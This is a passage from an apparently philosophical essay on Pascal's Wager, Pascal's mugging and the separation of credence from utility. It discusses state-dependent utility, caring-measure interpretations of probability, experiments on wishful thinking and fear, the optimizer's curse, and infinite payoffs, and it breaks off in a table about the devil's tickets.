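Evidence doesn't settle which description is right. The dark clouds have a likelihood ratio of 4, so they raise the original credence from 0.2 to 0.5 and the rescaled one from 0.5 to 0.8. On the original description, taking the umbrella is now worth −3 and leaving it −5. On the rescaled one, taking it is worth −1.2 and leaving it −2, so she takes it either way. In general, the probability of a state after evidence e is proportional to p(s) × k(s) × P(e | s), and more evidence doesn't remove k(s) from the product.

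The side-bet test fails here too. On the rescaled description, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to the commuter when it rains. She therefore pays only 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, even though her credence in rain is 0.5.

### State-dependent utility

A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, summarised in Greaves (2003), *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, seems to rule this out. If a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, such as preferring A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, then exactly one set of probabilities represents them. Her utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

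But Savage attaches utilities to consequences alone, so getting soaked has to be equally bad in every state. If the same consequence can have different utilities in different states, which economists call state-dependent utility, the probabilities are no longer unique.

Kadane, with Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, illustrated this in 1990 with uncertain exchange rates. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen next month, and a trader will pay the same price for each of three tickets, each of which pays a dollar at one of those rates. If a dollar is equally useful to her at every rate, her credence in each is one third. If a yen is equally useful at every rate, a dollar is worth more to her when it buys more yen, so the equal prices imply credences of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Her choices between tickets are consistent with either combination of credences and utilities.

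The economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 to settle the matter by asking people how they would choose if each state of the world had a given probability. Supposing that the chance of rain is one half, the commuter will take the umbrella if her original utilities are correct and leave it if the rescaled ones are. This works if she can answer such questions reliably. But someone who thinks probabilities are only degrees of caring could object that the commuter can't suppose a chance of one half without also supposing that she cares differently.

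Jacques Drèze considered people who can change how likely a state is. If an act changes the chance of rain, the total Z differs from act to act and no longer cancels, so rescaling can change the ranking. That helps with fires and floods, which people can take steps to prevent, but not with Pascal's Wager, because nobody can make God's existence more likely.

### Why rescaling is not inflation

Rescaling changes the probability and the utility together. Inflation raises the probability and leaves the utility alone, so it can change the choice.

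With 500 units to gain and 1 to lose, raising one's credence in God from 0.001 to 0.5 turns a bad bet into a good one. Rescaling with a k of 999 for God's existence and 1 for his non-existence raises the credence just as far, but it also cuts the reward from 500 to about 0.5. The expected gain is then about 0.25 and the expected loss 0.5, so wagering is still a bad bet.

The same test explains what went wrong with Pascal's Goldpan. The paperclip-making AI changed its credences but kept the original payoffs. If it had also divided each scheme's payoff by that scheme's promise, both payoffs would have been 1. Its two settings would then have been worth 0.7 and 0.3, the same ratio as with even credences and the original payoffs.

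The rescaling argument shows only that the division between credence and utility is partly conventional, and that anyone who changes the division must adjust both, so it does not justify inflating a credence. Someone could still say she has come to care more about worlds where God exists. That would be a real change in her preferences, but the size of God's reward would be a poor reason for it, because her utilities already include the reward.

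### Caring about possible worlds

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four things a probability might be:

1. A belief about which possible world is the real one.
2. A belief about which world I am in, if all possible worlds are real.
3. A measure of how real a world is, if some are more real than others.
4. A measure of how much I care about a world, if all of them are real.

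Dai thinks they all suffer from arbitrariness. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any particular prior contains information, such as a choice of universal machine. The weights can't all be equal, and there seems to be no reason to favour one world over another before anyone has observed anything. Saying that evolution gave us our priors doesn't help, because we can trust evolution only as far as it resembles Bayesian updating, and in that case it needed a prior too.

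Dai leans towards the fourth answer because people are perhaps allowed to have arbitrary values. The argument is modest, and Dai admits that it may just add another hard problem to the many about values.

One commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should care about simple worlds, where people die, instead of worlds where everything works out as they wish. Dai replied by asking whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If not, you already care about the worlds where the tickets lose.

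This is a good reply, because caring about a world is different from wanting to live in it. Someone who cares nine times as much about worlds where a coin lands heads may not want it to land heads. She would rather receive a dollar if it lands heads than if it lands tails. To care only about the worlds where her lottery ticket wins, she would have to be indifferent to her family's poverty in all the others.

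In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, David Matolcsi (2026) describes the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's proposal to care about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their mathematical laws. This leads to the same choices as the Solomonoff prior. Garrabrant plans for an orderly future because what happens in orderly worlds matters more to him, though he doesn't think such worlds are more likely to exist.

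### Greaves's caring measure

Greaves's reason for interpreting probability as caring comes from physics. In the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement splits the world into branches, and every possible result occurs in at least one of them. According to Greaves, a physicist who accepts this interpretation has nothing to be uncertain about before she measures whether a particle's spin is up or down. She knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down".

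She still has decisions to make. Greaves imagines that she can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, the successor who sees "up" will have to eat olives and the one who sees "down" will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither will eat anything. If she dislikes olives as much as she likes chocolate, she should sign exactly when she cares more about the successor who sees "down". Savage's axioms apply to her choices just as they would if she were uncertain, but the numbers they produce measure how much she cares about each successor.

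Greaves gives a person less freedom than Dai does to choose what to care about. Quantum mechanics assigns each branch a number, its squared amplitude, which physicists usually read as a probability. Greaves thinks a rational person should care about branches in proportion to that number. The number of branches depends on how finely one divides the world, so caring equally about every branch has no definite meaning, even though it sounds fairer.

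David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to derive the squared-amplitude rule from axioms of rational choice. Greaves objects to the axiom that the method of measurement makes no difference, because different methods can produce different patterns of branches and a person might care about the pattern. Greaves is therefore prepared to accept the rule without proof. On this version of the view, at least, promising the physicist a large reward can't increase the promise's weight, because it leaves every squared amplitude unchanged.

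### Surprise, calibration and evidence

Critics say the caring view leaves out much of what probabilities are for. Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, discusses a version on which every possible experience occurs. Many complicated worlds then look simple to the people in them, so a world that looks simple probably isn't, and we treat it as simple only because we care more about simple worlds. One commenter replied that most complicated worlds don't look simple. If so, the order we see should astonish us, and a theory that leads us to expect order has a large advantage over one on which we only value it.

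Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) explains surprise in terms of bets. On this account, we anticipate an event by spending time thinking about its consequences, and we are surprised when we have spent that time on something else. This adequately describes one disadvantage of being surprised, but it doesn't explain why the commuter will want to know the reason a coin landed heads 100 times in a row, even if none of her plans depended on it.

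The view also has difficulty explaining calibration. A forecaster's predictions are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on one in five of the mornings for which she gives a 20 per cent chance of rain. If her probabilities measured how much she cared about rainy mornings, it would be strange for them to match the weather records.

The rescaled commuter shows how a defender might respond. Suppose a newspaper pays her according to her Brier score, and money is worth a quarter as much to her when it rains. With her credence of 0.5 she does best to choose the forecast q that minimises

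0.5 × (1 − q)²/4 + 0.5 × q²

The answer is 0.2, so she publishes well-calibrated forecasts. But then the 0.5 affects nothing she does unless she first corrects it for her odd attitude to money in the rain, and the sensible convention is to call 0.2 her credence. Records of how often something happens give us a reason to draw the line between credence and utility in one particular place, but we have no such records for the existence of a god.

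Critics also ask why evidence should matter to someone whose probabilities are values. Matolcsi answers with the example of a policy of getting a sword if you have seen many dragons and not otherwise. This policy works well in worlds with dragons and in worlds without them, so someone who cares about both should adopt it. If she then sees no dragons, she follows the policy and doesn't get a sword, which is the same choice she would make if she updated by Bayes' rule.

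That explains why she should respond to evidence when choosing acts, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to believe a theory. Greaves argues that a person who changes her credence in quantum mechanics in any way other than by Bayes' rule will accept a series of bets that together lose money in every branch. But Greaves concedes that the argument doesn't apply to someone who says the results are irrelevant to the theory and never changes her credence in it.

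Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Benya's post, imagined a society divided over which measure of simplicity to use, and therefore over what result to expect from a huge collider experiment. If the measure is a matter of caring, the experiment does not settle the dispute, because the losing side can say that they live in a more complicated world than the ones they care most about, and that they never predicted otherwise.

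Kokotajlo objects more broadly that this defence would protect any belief. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains copies of you in solar systems with a teapot orbiting between Mars and Jupiter. You could "prove" that your own solar system has such a teapot by caring more about those copies than about the others. Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between this and his own weights, but said that from his point of view simple worlds really are more important, just as killing really is bad.

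That is consistent, but it concedes a lot. It also makes probabilities harder to share. A town council can multiply an adviser's credence in a large flood by the damage the town would suffer. But if his credence of 10 per cent measures how much he cares about worlds with floods, the council can use the number only if it cares about those worlds as much as he does.

### Bets that fail to define a probability

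In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi tries to define probabilities through bets with three kinds of prize, and this leads to the view that probabilities measure how much one cares.

The value of money can depend on which hypothesis is true, so bets made in money may not reveal a person's credences. Ten dollars is worth very little after hyperinflation, so someone who thinks hyperinflation quite likely may still refuse to bet on it at ten to one. For someone who wants to improve the distant future, the value of a dollar also depends on how much influence humanity will have, and therefore on how many alien civilisations there are, so her bets on aliens would be a poor guide to her credence in them.

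Using an experience as the prize, such as eating a piece of chocolate, avoids inflation but not every problem. Matolcsi tests this on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting it with probability p regardless of how the coin landed. Her probability of heads is supposed to be the p at which she is indifferent between the two options.

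If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the coin is worth ½ of a chocolate to her and the fixed chance is worth ½p + ½(2p). Setting these equal gives p = 1/3. If the second identical chocolate adds nothing, the fixed chance is worth ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²), and p is about 0.382. Her probability of heads therefore depends on her philosophical opinion about whether repeating an identical experience adds value.

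The last prize is a happy planet that appears too far away for anything on Earth to affect it. This prize works for hyperinflation but not for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. It may also fail for the number of alien civilisations, since one more happy planet might add less value to a universe that already has many.

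These are all cases of state-dependent utility. Each prize is worth more in some states than in others, and no further bet can show that a prize is worth the same in all of them. Matolcsi concludes that probability is useful for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, but not for every question. One reader objected that the problem lies with bets, and that how likely something is is a separate idea from how one would bet on it. That seems right, because someone who can't find a suitable prize for a bet on aliens may still have good or bad evidence about them.

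### The reverse wager

Matolcsi's policy is to act mostly as if we are not in a simulation, and to assume this even when answering everyday questions, such as the chance of rain. Matolcsi calls the reasoning behind this the Reverse Pascal's Wager. The gods, meaning the simulators, almost certainly exist, but our actions matter much more if they don't, so we should act as if they don't.

Suppose each real decision has 1,000 simulated copies, and the choice makes a difference of 1 unit if it is simulated and a billion units if it is real. The credence that it is real is 1/1,001. Multiplying credence by stakes gives the hypothesis that it is real a decision weight of about a million, and the simulation hypothesis a weight of just under 1.

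This is a legitimate use of stakes, because the credence in a simulation remains at 99.9 per cent. With N copies for each real decision and V units at stake in the real one, reality has more weight only if V is greater than N. Simulators would reduce this advantage if they ran more copies of more important decisions. Matolcsi thinks the best actions would be much the same inside a simulation anyway, in which case the wager matters less.

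It is also a Pascalian argument, so anyone who accepts it needs some other reason to turn down Pascal and the mugger.

### Weights for the supernatural

Matolcsi's reason is that utility is limited. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last post of the sequence, Matolcsi gives weights to many ways of distributing care over worlds and moments, and caps the utility available from each at its weight. If one of them has a weight of 2 per cent, filling its worlds with joy achieves 2 per cent of everything Matolcsi wants, and learning that they contain a hundred times as many stars doesn't change that.

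Only about 0.1 per cent of Matolcsi's initial weight goes to caring about mathematically simple worlds. Much of the rest goes to dramatic worlds, beautiful ones and others that Matolcsi calls "mystical". One of Matolcsi's distributions weights worlds by how good they are, which makes it a utility-proportional prior adopted openly as a value. Someone who values happiness and also weights each world by its happiness behaves like someone who weights worlds equally and values the square of happiness. Her preference is unusual, but it involves no mistake about which world she is in. Another of Matolcsi's distributions gives the most weight to the worst worlds.

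Observation then shifts the balance, because our world seems to run on a few simple laws and has no dragons. A person here can influence the most dramatic worlds only by some strange route, such as a god who recruits helpers from dull ones. After allowing for this, Matolcsi estimates that about 20 per cent of a person's influence concerns the mystical distributions, then lowers the figure to 1 per cent because it would be so hard to know what to do for them. The main practical advice for that 1 per cent is to become wiser and more virtuous.

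Existing religions do offer specific instructions, so Matolcsi works out their share separately.

| Consideration | Effect | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| The world looks as if simple laws govern it | | 20% |
| God would have to send prophets but otherwise stay hidden | divide by 100 | 0.2% |
| Matolcsi's actions matter less if a religion is true | divide by 5 | 0.04% |
| Religions neglect much of what Matolcsi values | divide by 3 | about 0.01% |

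This is roughly 1 in 10,000. Matolcsi would rather not give a probability that Jesus rose from the dead, but if pressed will say 1 in 20,000. Reports of miracles hardly change the figure, because the hypothesis already includes a God who performs a few miracles and keeps them ambiguous. An infinite reward can't change it either, since the cap stops a religion from gaining influence by promising more. The cap is what defeats Pascal's Wager here, and it would also defeat it for someone with ordinary credences and bounded utility.

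The figure is also a decision weight, not a credence. The last two divisions in the table concern what is at stake for Matolcsi, and without them the result would be 1 in 500. A friend should therefore not multiply the figure by her own stakes.

Matolcsi worries that one can keep inventing weights until they give the answer one wanted. Another of the post's examples shows how easy that is. Suppose two theories of physics seem equally plausible, but one allows life at each of a million values of some constant, while the other allows it at only one value, which the theory doesn't predict. The self-indication assumption lowers the second theory's probability to about one in a million. Matolcsi finds this too harsh, and so gives some weight to all the worlds with life taken together and a tenth as much to each theory's worlds with life taken separately, which puts the second theory at 8.3 per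 cent. Matolcsi admits that the numbers are made up but thinks the result sounds about right. Doubling the two smaller weights would have made it 14 per cent, and a believer who wanted more weight for her own god could adjust her numbers in the same way.

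## Checking an estimate for distortion by the stakes

Someone who adjusts her weights until the wager favours her own god knows what she has done, but stakes can also change an estimate without the estimator noticing. The flood adviser who said 45 per cent may have multiplied the probability by the damage without saying so. But he may also have pictured a flooded town so often that a large flood came to seem likely, or rounded up because he would rather be blamed for an unnecessary barrier than for a flooded street.

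Experimenters can look for distortion by giving two groups the same evidence and different stakes. If the stakes aren't evidence, the two groups should give the same estimates on average.

### Wanting an outcome

Psychologists call expecting something because one wants it "desirability bias" or "wishful thinking". Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 per cent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out that such figures don't show that hope caused the expectation, because some voters may back whoever they think will win. Their review therefore includes only experiments in which the researchers varied what participants wanted and the participants had no real control over the outcome.

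In most of these experiments, participants learned what share of a pack of cards was marked and whether drawing a marked card would win or lose them something, then said whether they expected to draw one. The original version, from 1951, tested children. When one card in ten was a picture card, almost half of them expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Later experiments with adults found smaller effects.

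| What the researchers asked for | Participants | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction in a game of chance | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| A probability or confidence rating in a game of chance | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| A probability in a contest or other realistic event | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

The first row shows a substantial effect. If 40 per cent of people predict a marked card when it would cost them money, about 60 per cent predict one when it would pay. But wanting the card has almost no effect on the probabilities people give. Asking for probabilities is a weak test of their beliefs, because someone who has just heard that half the pack is marked can repeat that figure.

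The realistic events are a better test, but their average effect comes from only five experiments. The largest effect came from people judging whether a teammate would beat an opponent at darts. *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009) argues that a wish to protect the team's image could explain it. Two other experiments found no significant effect but didn't report enough detail to be included, so the average of 0.20 is probably too high.

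In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues used contests for which participants were given no probabilities. Participants came to prefer one contestant, watched most of a close basketball game or endurance race, and then said either who would win or who was more likely to win. Both questions had the same two possible answers, but people favoured their preferred contestant more when predicting, so a prediction such as "We will win" is poor evidence of the speaker's credence. Park and colleagues suggest that people think a prediction leaves more room for a hunch.

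In the card experiments, a side bet doesn't settle whether the stakes distorted the bettor's estimate, because she already has a stake in the draw. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that she may avoid betting on a card that would cost her money simply because she dislikes betting against herself.

### Fearing an outcome

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, studied threats instead of prizes. They showed people a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells representing the trees in an orchard, and asked how likely a farmer's daughter was to pick a bad apple if she chose at random. Both groups saw the same grids, but one read that the bad apples tasted sour and the other that they were deadly.

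People gave higher estimates when the apples were deadly. This held in three experiments, with 73, 100 and 227 participants, and the third used new colours and proportions. The effect was small, accounting for about 9, 4 and 2 per cent of the variation between people.

Harris's thesis adds two experiments that found no such effect. In these, a plane had to drop a bomb, which might land in a river or on the surrounding land. Estimates of the chance that it would hit land were about the same whether the land was a crowded city or empty fields.

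The farmer might still keep his daughter out of the orchard, whereas nobody could do anything about the bomb. If he relies on the estimate, guessing too low could do far more harm than guessing too high. Suppose someone looks at the grid and thinks the share of deadly trees is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. Her credence that a random apple is deadly is then 50 per cent. But if each point of underestimation does nine times as much harm as each point of overestimation, she minimises the expected harm by reporting 58 per cent, which she thinks has a 90 per cent chance of being at least as high as the true share.

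To test this explanation, the researchers gave 192 people the deadly version. Some read that the farmer could do nothing more to protect his daughter. Others read that he was considering an electric fence and wanted an estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates. In a further experiment with 205 people, about debris from training flights, the average estimate was highest when the debris could kill people and the air force was still choosing a site. But the effect of severity did not differ significantly between people who read that a decision remained and those who read that none did, so the support for the explanation is moderate.

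The extra points in the orchard therefore probably reflect caution in reporting, not a change in belief. Such a report may be good advice for the farmer, but if he treats it as a probability and multiplies it by the value of his daughter's life, he will count the danger twice.

### Paying for accuracy

Paying people for accurate answers gives them a reason to report what they believe. If someone has adjusted her answer out of caution or loyalty, a large enough payment should move it back towards her belief. If the stakes have changed the belief itself, she already thinks her answer is right, so the payment may not change it.

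Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants said which of two types of pattern had appeared on a screen. One type brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in later experiments, a loss of money. A correct answer could earn a bonus, but the answer had no effect on the shock or loss.

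People were worse at identifying the patterns that threatened them. In the first three experiments, raising the bonus did not reduce this bias, even though some bonuses were up to 200 times larger than others and people took longer to answer when more was at stake. In the fourth, people could look at the pattern for as long as they liked, and a higher bonus reduced the bias among those who put in more effort and became more accurate. In the fifth, the bias reappeared with losses, but people were pessimistic about gains.

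This is good evidence that stakes can change what people believe. The threat lowered estimates here and raised them in the orchard, but the two results are compatible, because a high estimate is useful when someone can still prevent the harm and a low one is comforting when nobody can.

Evidence about hoped-for gains is less consistent. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) found that football fans stayed too optimistic about their favourite teams all season, despite payments for accuracy and plenty of feedback. Mayraz (2013) paid people according to the future price of an asset. Those who would gain from a high price predicted higher prices than those who would gain from a low one, and a large accuracy bonus did not shrink the difference. Hedging would have pushed their predictions the other way, since someone who predicts the outcome she doesn't want can earn the accuracy bonus if it happens.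 But Engelmann and colleagues report that a 2022 replication of Mayraz's earlier work found pessimism.

Payment can itself distort the beliefs people report. The binarized scoring rule, a standard method, rewards accuracy with a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in 2022 that it distorts reported beliefs. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed from the original data that it pulls reports towards the middle of the scale, and Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, describes a new run of the experiment designed to probe other explanations. For an improbable hypothesis, this pull looks just like inflation by the stakes. Someone with a credence of 1 per cent might report 5 per cent with nothing else at stake. Comparing two groups under the same payment rule is therefore safer than trusting either group's figure.

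| Change to the question | If the stakes changed the belief | If they changed only the report |
|---|---|---|
| Remove any decision that depends on the answer | The distortion should remain | It should disappear |
| Ask for a probability instead of a prediction | It should remain | It should shrink if hunches caused it |
| Pay for accuracy | It should remain, unless people can gather better evidence | It should shrink |

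### Imagining extreme outcomes more often

People may overestimate how likely dramatic events are because such events come to mind easily. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018) that this habit can be efficient. Suppose a motorcyclist without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster with a utility of −1,000,000,000, and nothing else that could happen matters much. If she imagines rides in proportion to their probability, she needs to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of including the disaster.

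Utility-weighted sampling avoids this by drawing outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the size of their utility. The disaster then appears in more than 99 per cent of samples. The rider corrects for having imagined it so often by weighting each sample by one over the size of its utility before averaging.

Suppose an act has a 1 per cent chance of a utility of −1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of a utility of 1. If each outcome is sampled in proportion to its probability times the size of its utility, the disaster has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the ordinary outcome has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Eleven samples would then typically include ten disasters and one ordinary outcome.

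| | Probability of disaster | Expected utility of the act |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 1% | −9.01 |
| Samples without the correction | 91% | −909 |
| Samples with the correction | 1% | −8.91 |

With the correction, the ten disasters have a combined weight of 10/1,000 = 0.01, and the ordinary outcome has a weight of 1. Someone who skipped this step would give up as much as 909 units to avoid an act whose expected loss is 9. She would make the treasurer's mistake in her own head, because how often she imagined the disaster already reflected how bad it was.

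The correction works only if the samples include both outcomes. There is about a 35 per cent chance that all 11 are disasters, and then no reweighting can bring the estimated probability below 100 per cent. With 50 samples, that chance falls below 1 per cent. A few samples may therefore be enough to make a good choice but give a very inaccurate credence. In Lieder and colleagues' example of Russian roulette, a player who draws a single sample will almost certainly refuse to play, but will also value the game as if death were certain, when its probability is one in six.

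They also asked people to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, with a bonus for accuracy. Excluding inattentive participants left 78. The more extreme an event seemed, the more participants tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Participants overestimated murders by a factor of 159 but slightly underestimated headaches. This fits the theory, but murder is also much rarer than headaches, and Harris notes that people tend to overestimate low frequencies anyway.

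### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the best of several options can produce an overestimate even if nobody hopes for or fears anything. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, Ben-Haim (2020) quotes their simplest case, in which three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is too high by 0.85 on average, because the chooser picks the option with the most favorable error.

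The curse weakens if one option really is better. If the three are worth 0, 1 and 2, the chooser picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and her average disappointment falls to 0.54. *The Optimizer's Curse* originally gave 0.22, a figure that Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction traced to an error in their simulation. The curse gets worse with more options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, gives a disappointment of about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options.

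Small probabilities leave room for much larger errors. Suppose a charity compares 100 schemes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives. Its analysts' errors in estimating that chance follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The highest of their 100 estimates will typically be about 300 times too high, so the charity will choose a scheme that it expects to save about 300 lives on average, when the true average is one.

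The remedy is to shrink the estimates before comparing them, as Karnofsky did. A hierarchical Bayesian model uses the whole set of estimates to determine how much to shrink each one. If the estimates differ by little more than their errors would explain, most of the differences are noise. For example, suppose the true values of 30 projects and the errors in their estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.9 above the average, and the model will correctly halve it to about 1.4. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a paper by its author and a colleague that used the same kind of model a year after Smith and Winkler.

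To use this method, analysts need a good idea of how large the errors in their estimates are. They can learn this for projects whose results they later see, but nobody has a record of past estimates for gods or muggers.

### Arguing that a probability cannot be negligible

People sometimes defend an improbable hypothesis by saying that a doubter must give it at least a modest probability, such as 1 per cent, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, criticises this move in arguments for longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a priority. Many of these arguments rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis. In a strong form, it holds that the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects is high now, will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and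 will then stay low for a million years or longer. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had written that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

Thorstad replies that most detailed claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because they exclude one another. One example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Thorstad would readily give this less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰, and argues that anyone who gives the time of perils a much higher probability should provide evidence for it.

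In the comments, Chappell answered that the 1 per cent was only an illustration, and that showing a hypothesis to be probably false doesn't show that its expected value is small. Chappell also denied that the burden of proof falls on one side, since people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible before seeing any arguments. Another commenter, David Mathers, objected to the comparison with carols because people generally want to avoid disasters and may keep working to prevent them, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols.

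Chappell is right that "probably false" is not enough, and Mathers gives a real reason to think the time of perils more likely than the time of carols. But neither point shows that 1 per cent is a minimum. That figure needs evidence, and the number of lives at stake is not evidence for it.

Thorstad also argues that repeating the move greatly lowers the expected value, because a defender who uses it for every doubtful step has to multiply all the small probabilities together. How much it falls depends on the figures. If a future of 10⁵² lives depends on twelve independent steps with a probability of 1 per cent each, the expected number of lives is still 10²⁸. If each step has a probability of one in 100,000, it is 10⁻⁸. Judging whether the argument works therefore requires examining the evidence for each step.

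### A checklist

These questions can help the town council, or anyone else, to check a probability for distortion by the stakes:

1. Was the number fixed before anyone named the stakes? The council could ask a hydrologist how likely the river is to rise above six metres, without saying what stands at that height.
2. Does the number survive a change of payoff? The council could give the same river records to someone else and describe the valley as empty. It should ask a different person, because someone who answers twice will probably try to be consistent. A change is legitimate only if the size of the stakes is evidence, which the test of the disinterested friend can show.
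3. Do rival hypotheses get equal scrutiny? An adviser who spends a month working out how a large flood could happen should spend as long on how the river could stay within its banks. Someone considering a god who rewards belief should ask for the same quality of evidence about gods who punish it. She should also ask how many hypotheses the person recommending this one looked at first, because the most promising of 100 needs a larger correction than one that nobody selected for its promise.

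## Choosing when a tiny probability of a vast payoff remains

A probability can pass all these checks and still lead to an unwelcome conclusion. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives an example called Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Suppose her credence that the research will succeed is 10⁻²⁰, and success would make 10³⁰ blissful lives possible. The research then has an expected value of ten billion lives, compared with one for the bednets.

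If she lowers her credence from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ only because she dislikes the conclusion, she makes the same kind of mistake as someone who raises a credence because of the promised payoff. The mistake would also affect her later decisions. Suppose an experiment then supports the research with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁹. Her original credence would rise to about 9 per cent, which is worth taking seriously, but the reduced one would rise only to 10⁻²¹.

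If 10⁻²⁰ is her honest credence, she should keep it. She can instead change how much she values the lives, or the rule she uses to combine values with credences.

### When the payoff is infinite

Pascal's calculation gives wagering for God an infinite expected utility at any positive credence. Hájek points out that it does the same for half-hearted strategies. Suppose a man tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. If wagering against God has a finite expected utility of f, the coin toss has an expected utility of

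½ × ∞ + ½ × f = ∞

Wagering for God only if a die lands on six is just as good as wagering for God outright, because a sixth of infinity is still infinity. Going for a beer is just as good too, as long as there is some chance that the drinker will end up wagering for God anyway. Every act then has the same expected utility, so Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises.

George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties by choosing the act that gives the best chance of the prize. That rules out the coin and the die, but Hájek replies that the tie-breaker is an extra premise, so the original argument is still invalid. Hájek and Jackson discuss a more basic repair, which is to represent the infinite reward by a number that gets smaller when multiplied by a probability below 1, because a 0.9 chance of the reward is surely better than a 0.1 chance.

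In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes, and identifies an infinite sum with the sequence of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + … the totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the number this sequence represents ω. For 2 + 2 + 2 + … the totals are twice as large, so the sum is 2ω.

This helps with the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the total is ω. An even chance of playing the gamble is worth only ω/2. Similarly, if salvation is worth ω and the credence in God is p, wagering outright is worth about pω, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth about half that.

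Ord's theory does not settle every infinite sum. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, and whether the theory makes the sum positive or negative infinity depends on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the hyperreals. The expected utilities in de Blanc's theorems can swing in a similar way as vast promises and vast threats are added, so the hyperreals may not determine which act is better for someone with a length-penalty prior.

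The repair also conflicts with Pascal's theology. He wrote that adding one to infinity changes nothing, and Hájek takes him to mean that nothing could be better than salvation. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, so the repair allows for something better. Hájek and Jackson describe philosophers who would rather give up this part of Pascal's view than be indifferent between a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of heaven. Giving it up seems the better choice for anyone who cares more about the argument than about Pascal.

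Rival gods are a further problem. If two gods each offer an infinite reward to their own followers only, following either has an expected utility of ∞, so Pascal's calculation gives no reason to prefer one. If each also damns the other's followers, the expected utilities are ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. With hyperreal utilities the choice depends on the credences, as it should, but also on the size of the promises. Following a god with a credence of 0.01 who offers ω has an expected utility of 0.01ω, while following one with a credence of 0.0001 who offers 1,000ω has an expected utility of 0.1ω. Like the mugger, the less credible god offers the higher expected utility by promising more.

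In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) apply the idea of rival gods to finite promises. For every mugger who would reward you for paying, they suppose a possible mugger who would reward you equally for refusing. As with the opposite threats in Yudkowsky's story, the two rewards cancel out only if the two muggers are exactly equally likely.

### The devil's tickets

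Every way of avoiding long shots has a drawback, even with finite payoffs, where the paradox of half-hearted strategies does not arise. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) shows this with a story. A dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives her ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability of getting them by only 0.1 per cent.

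| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
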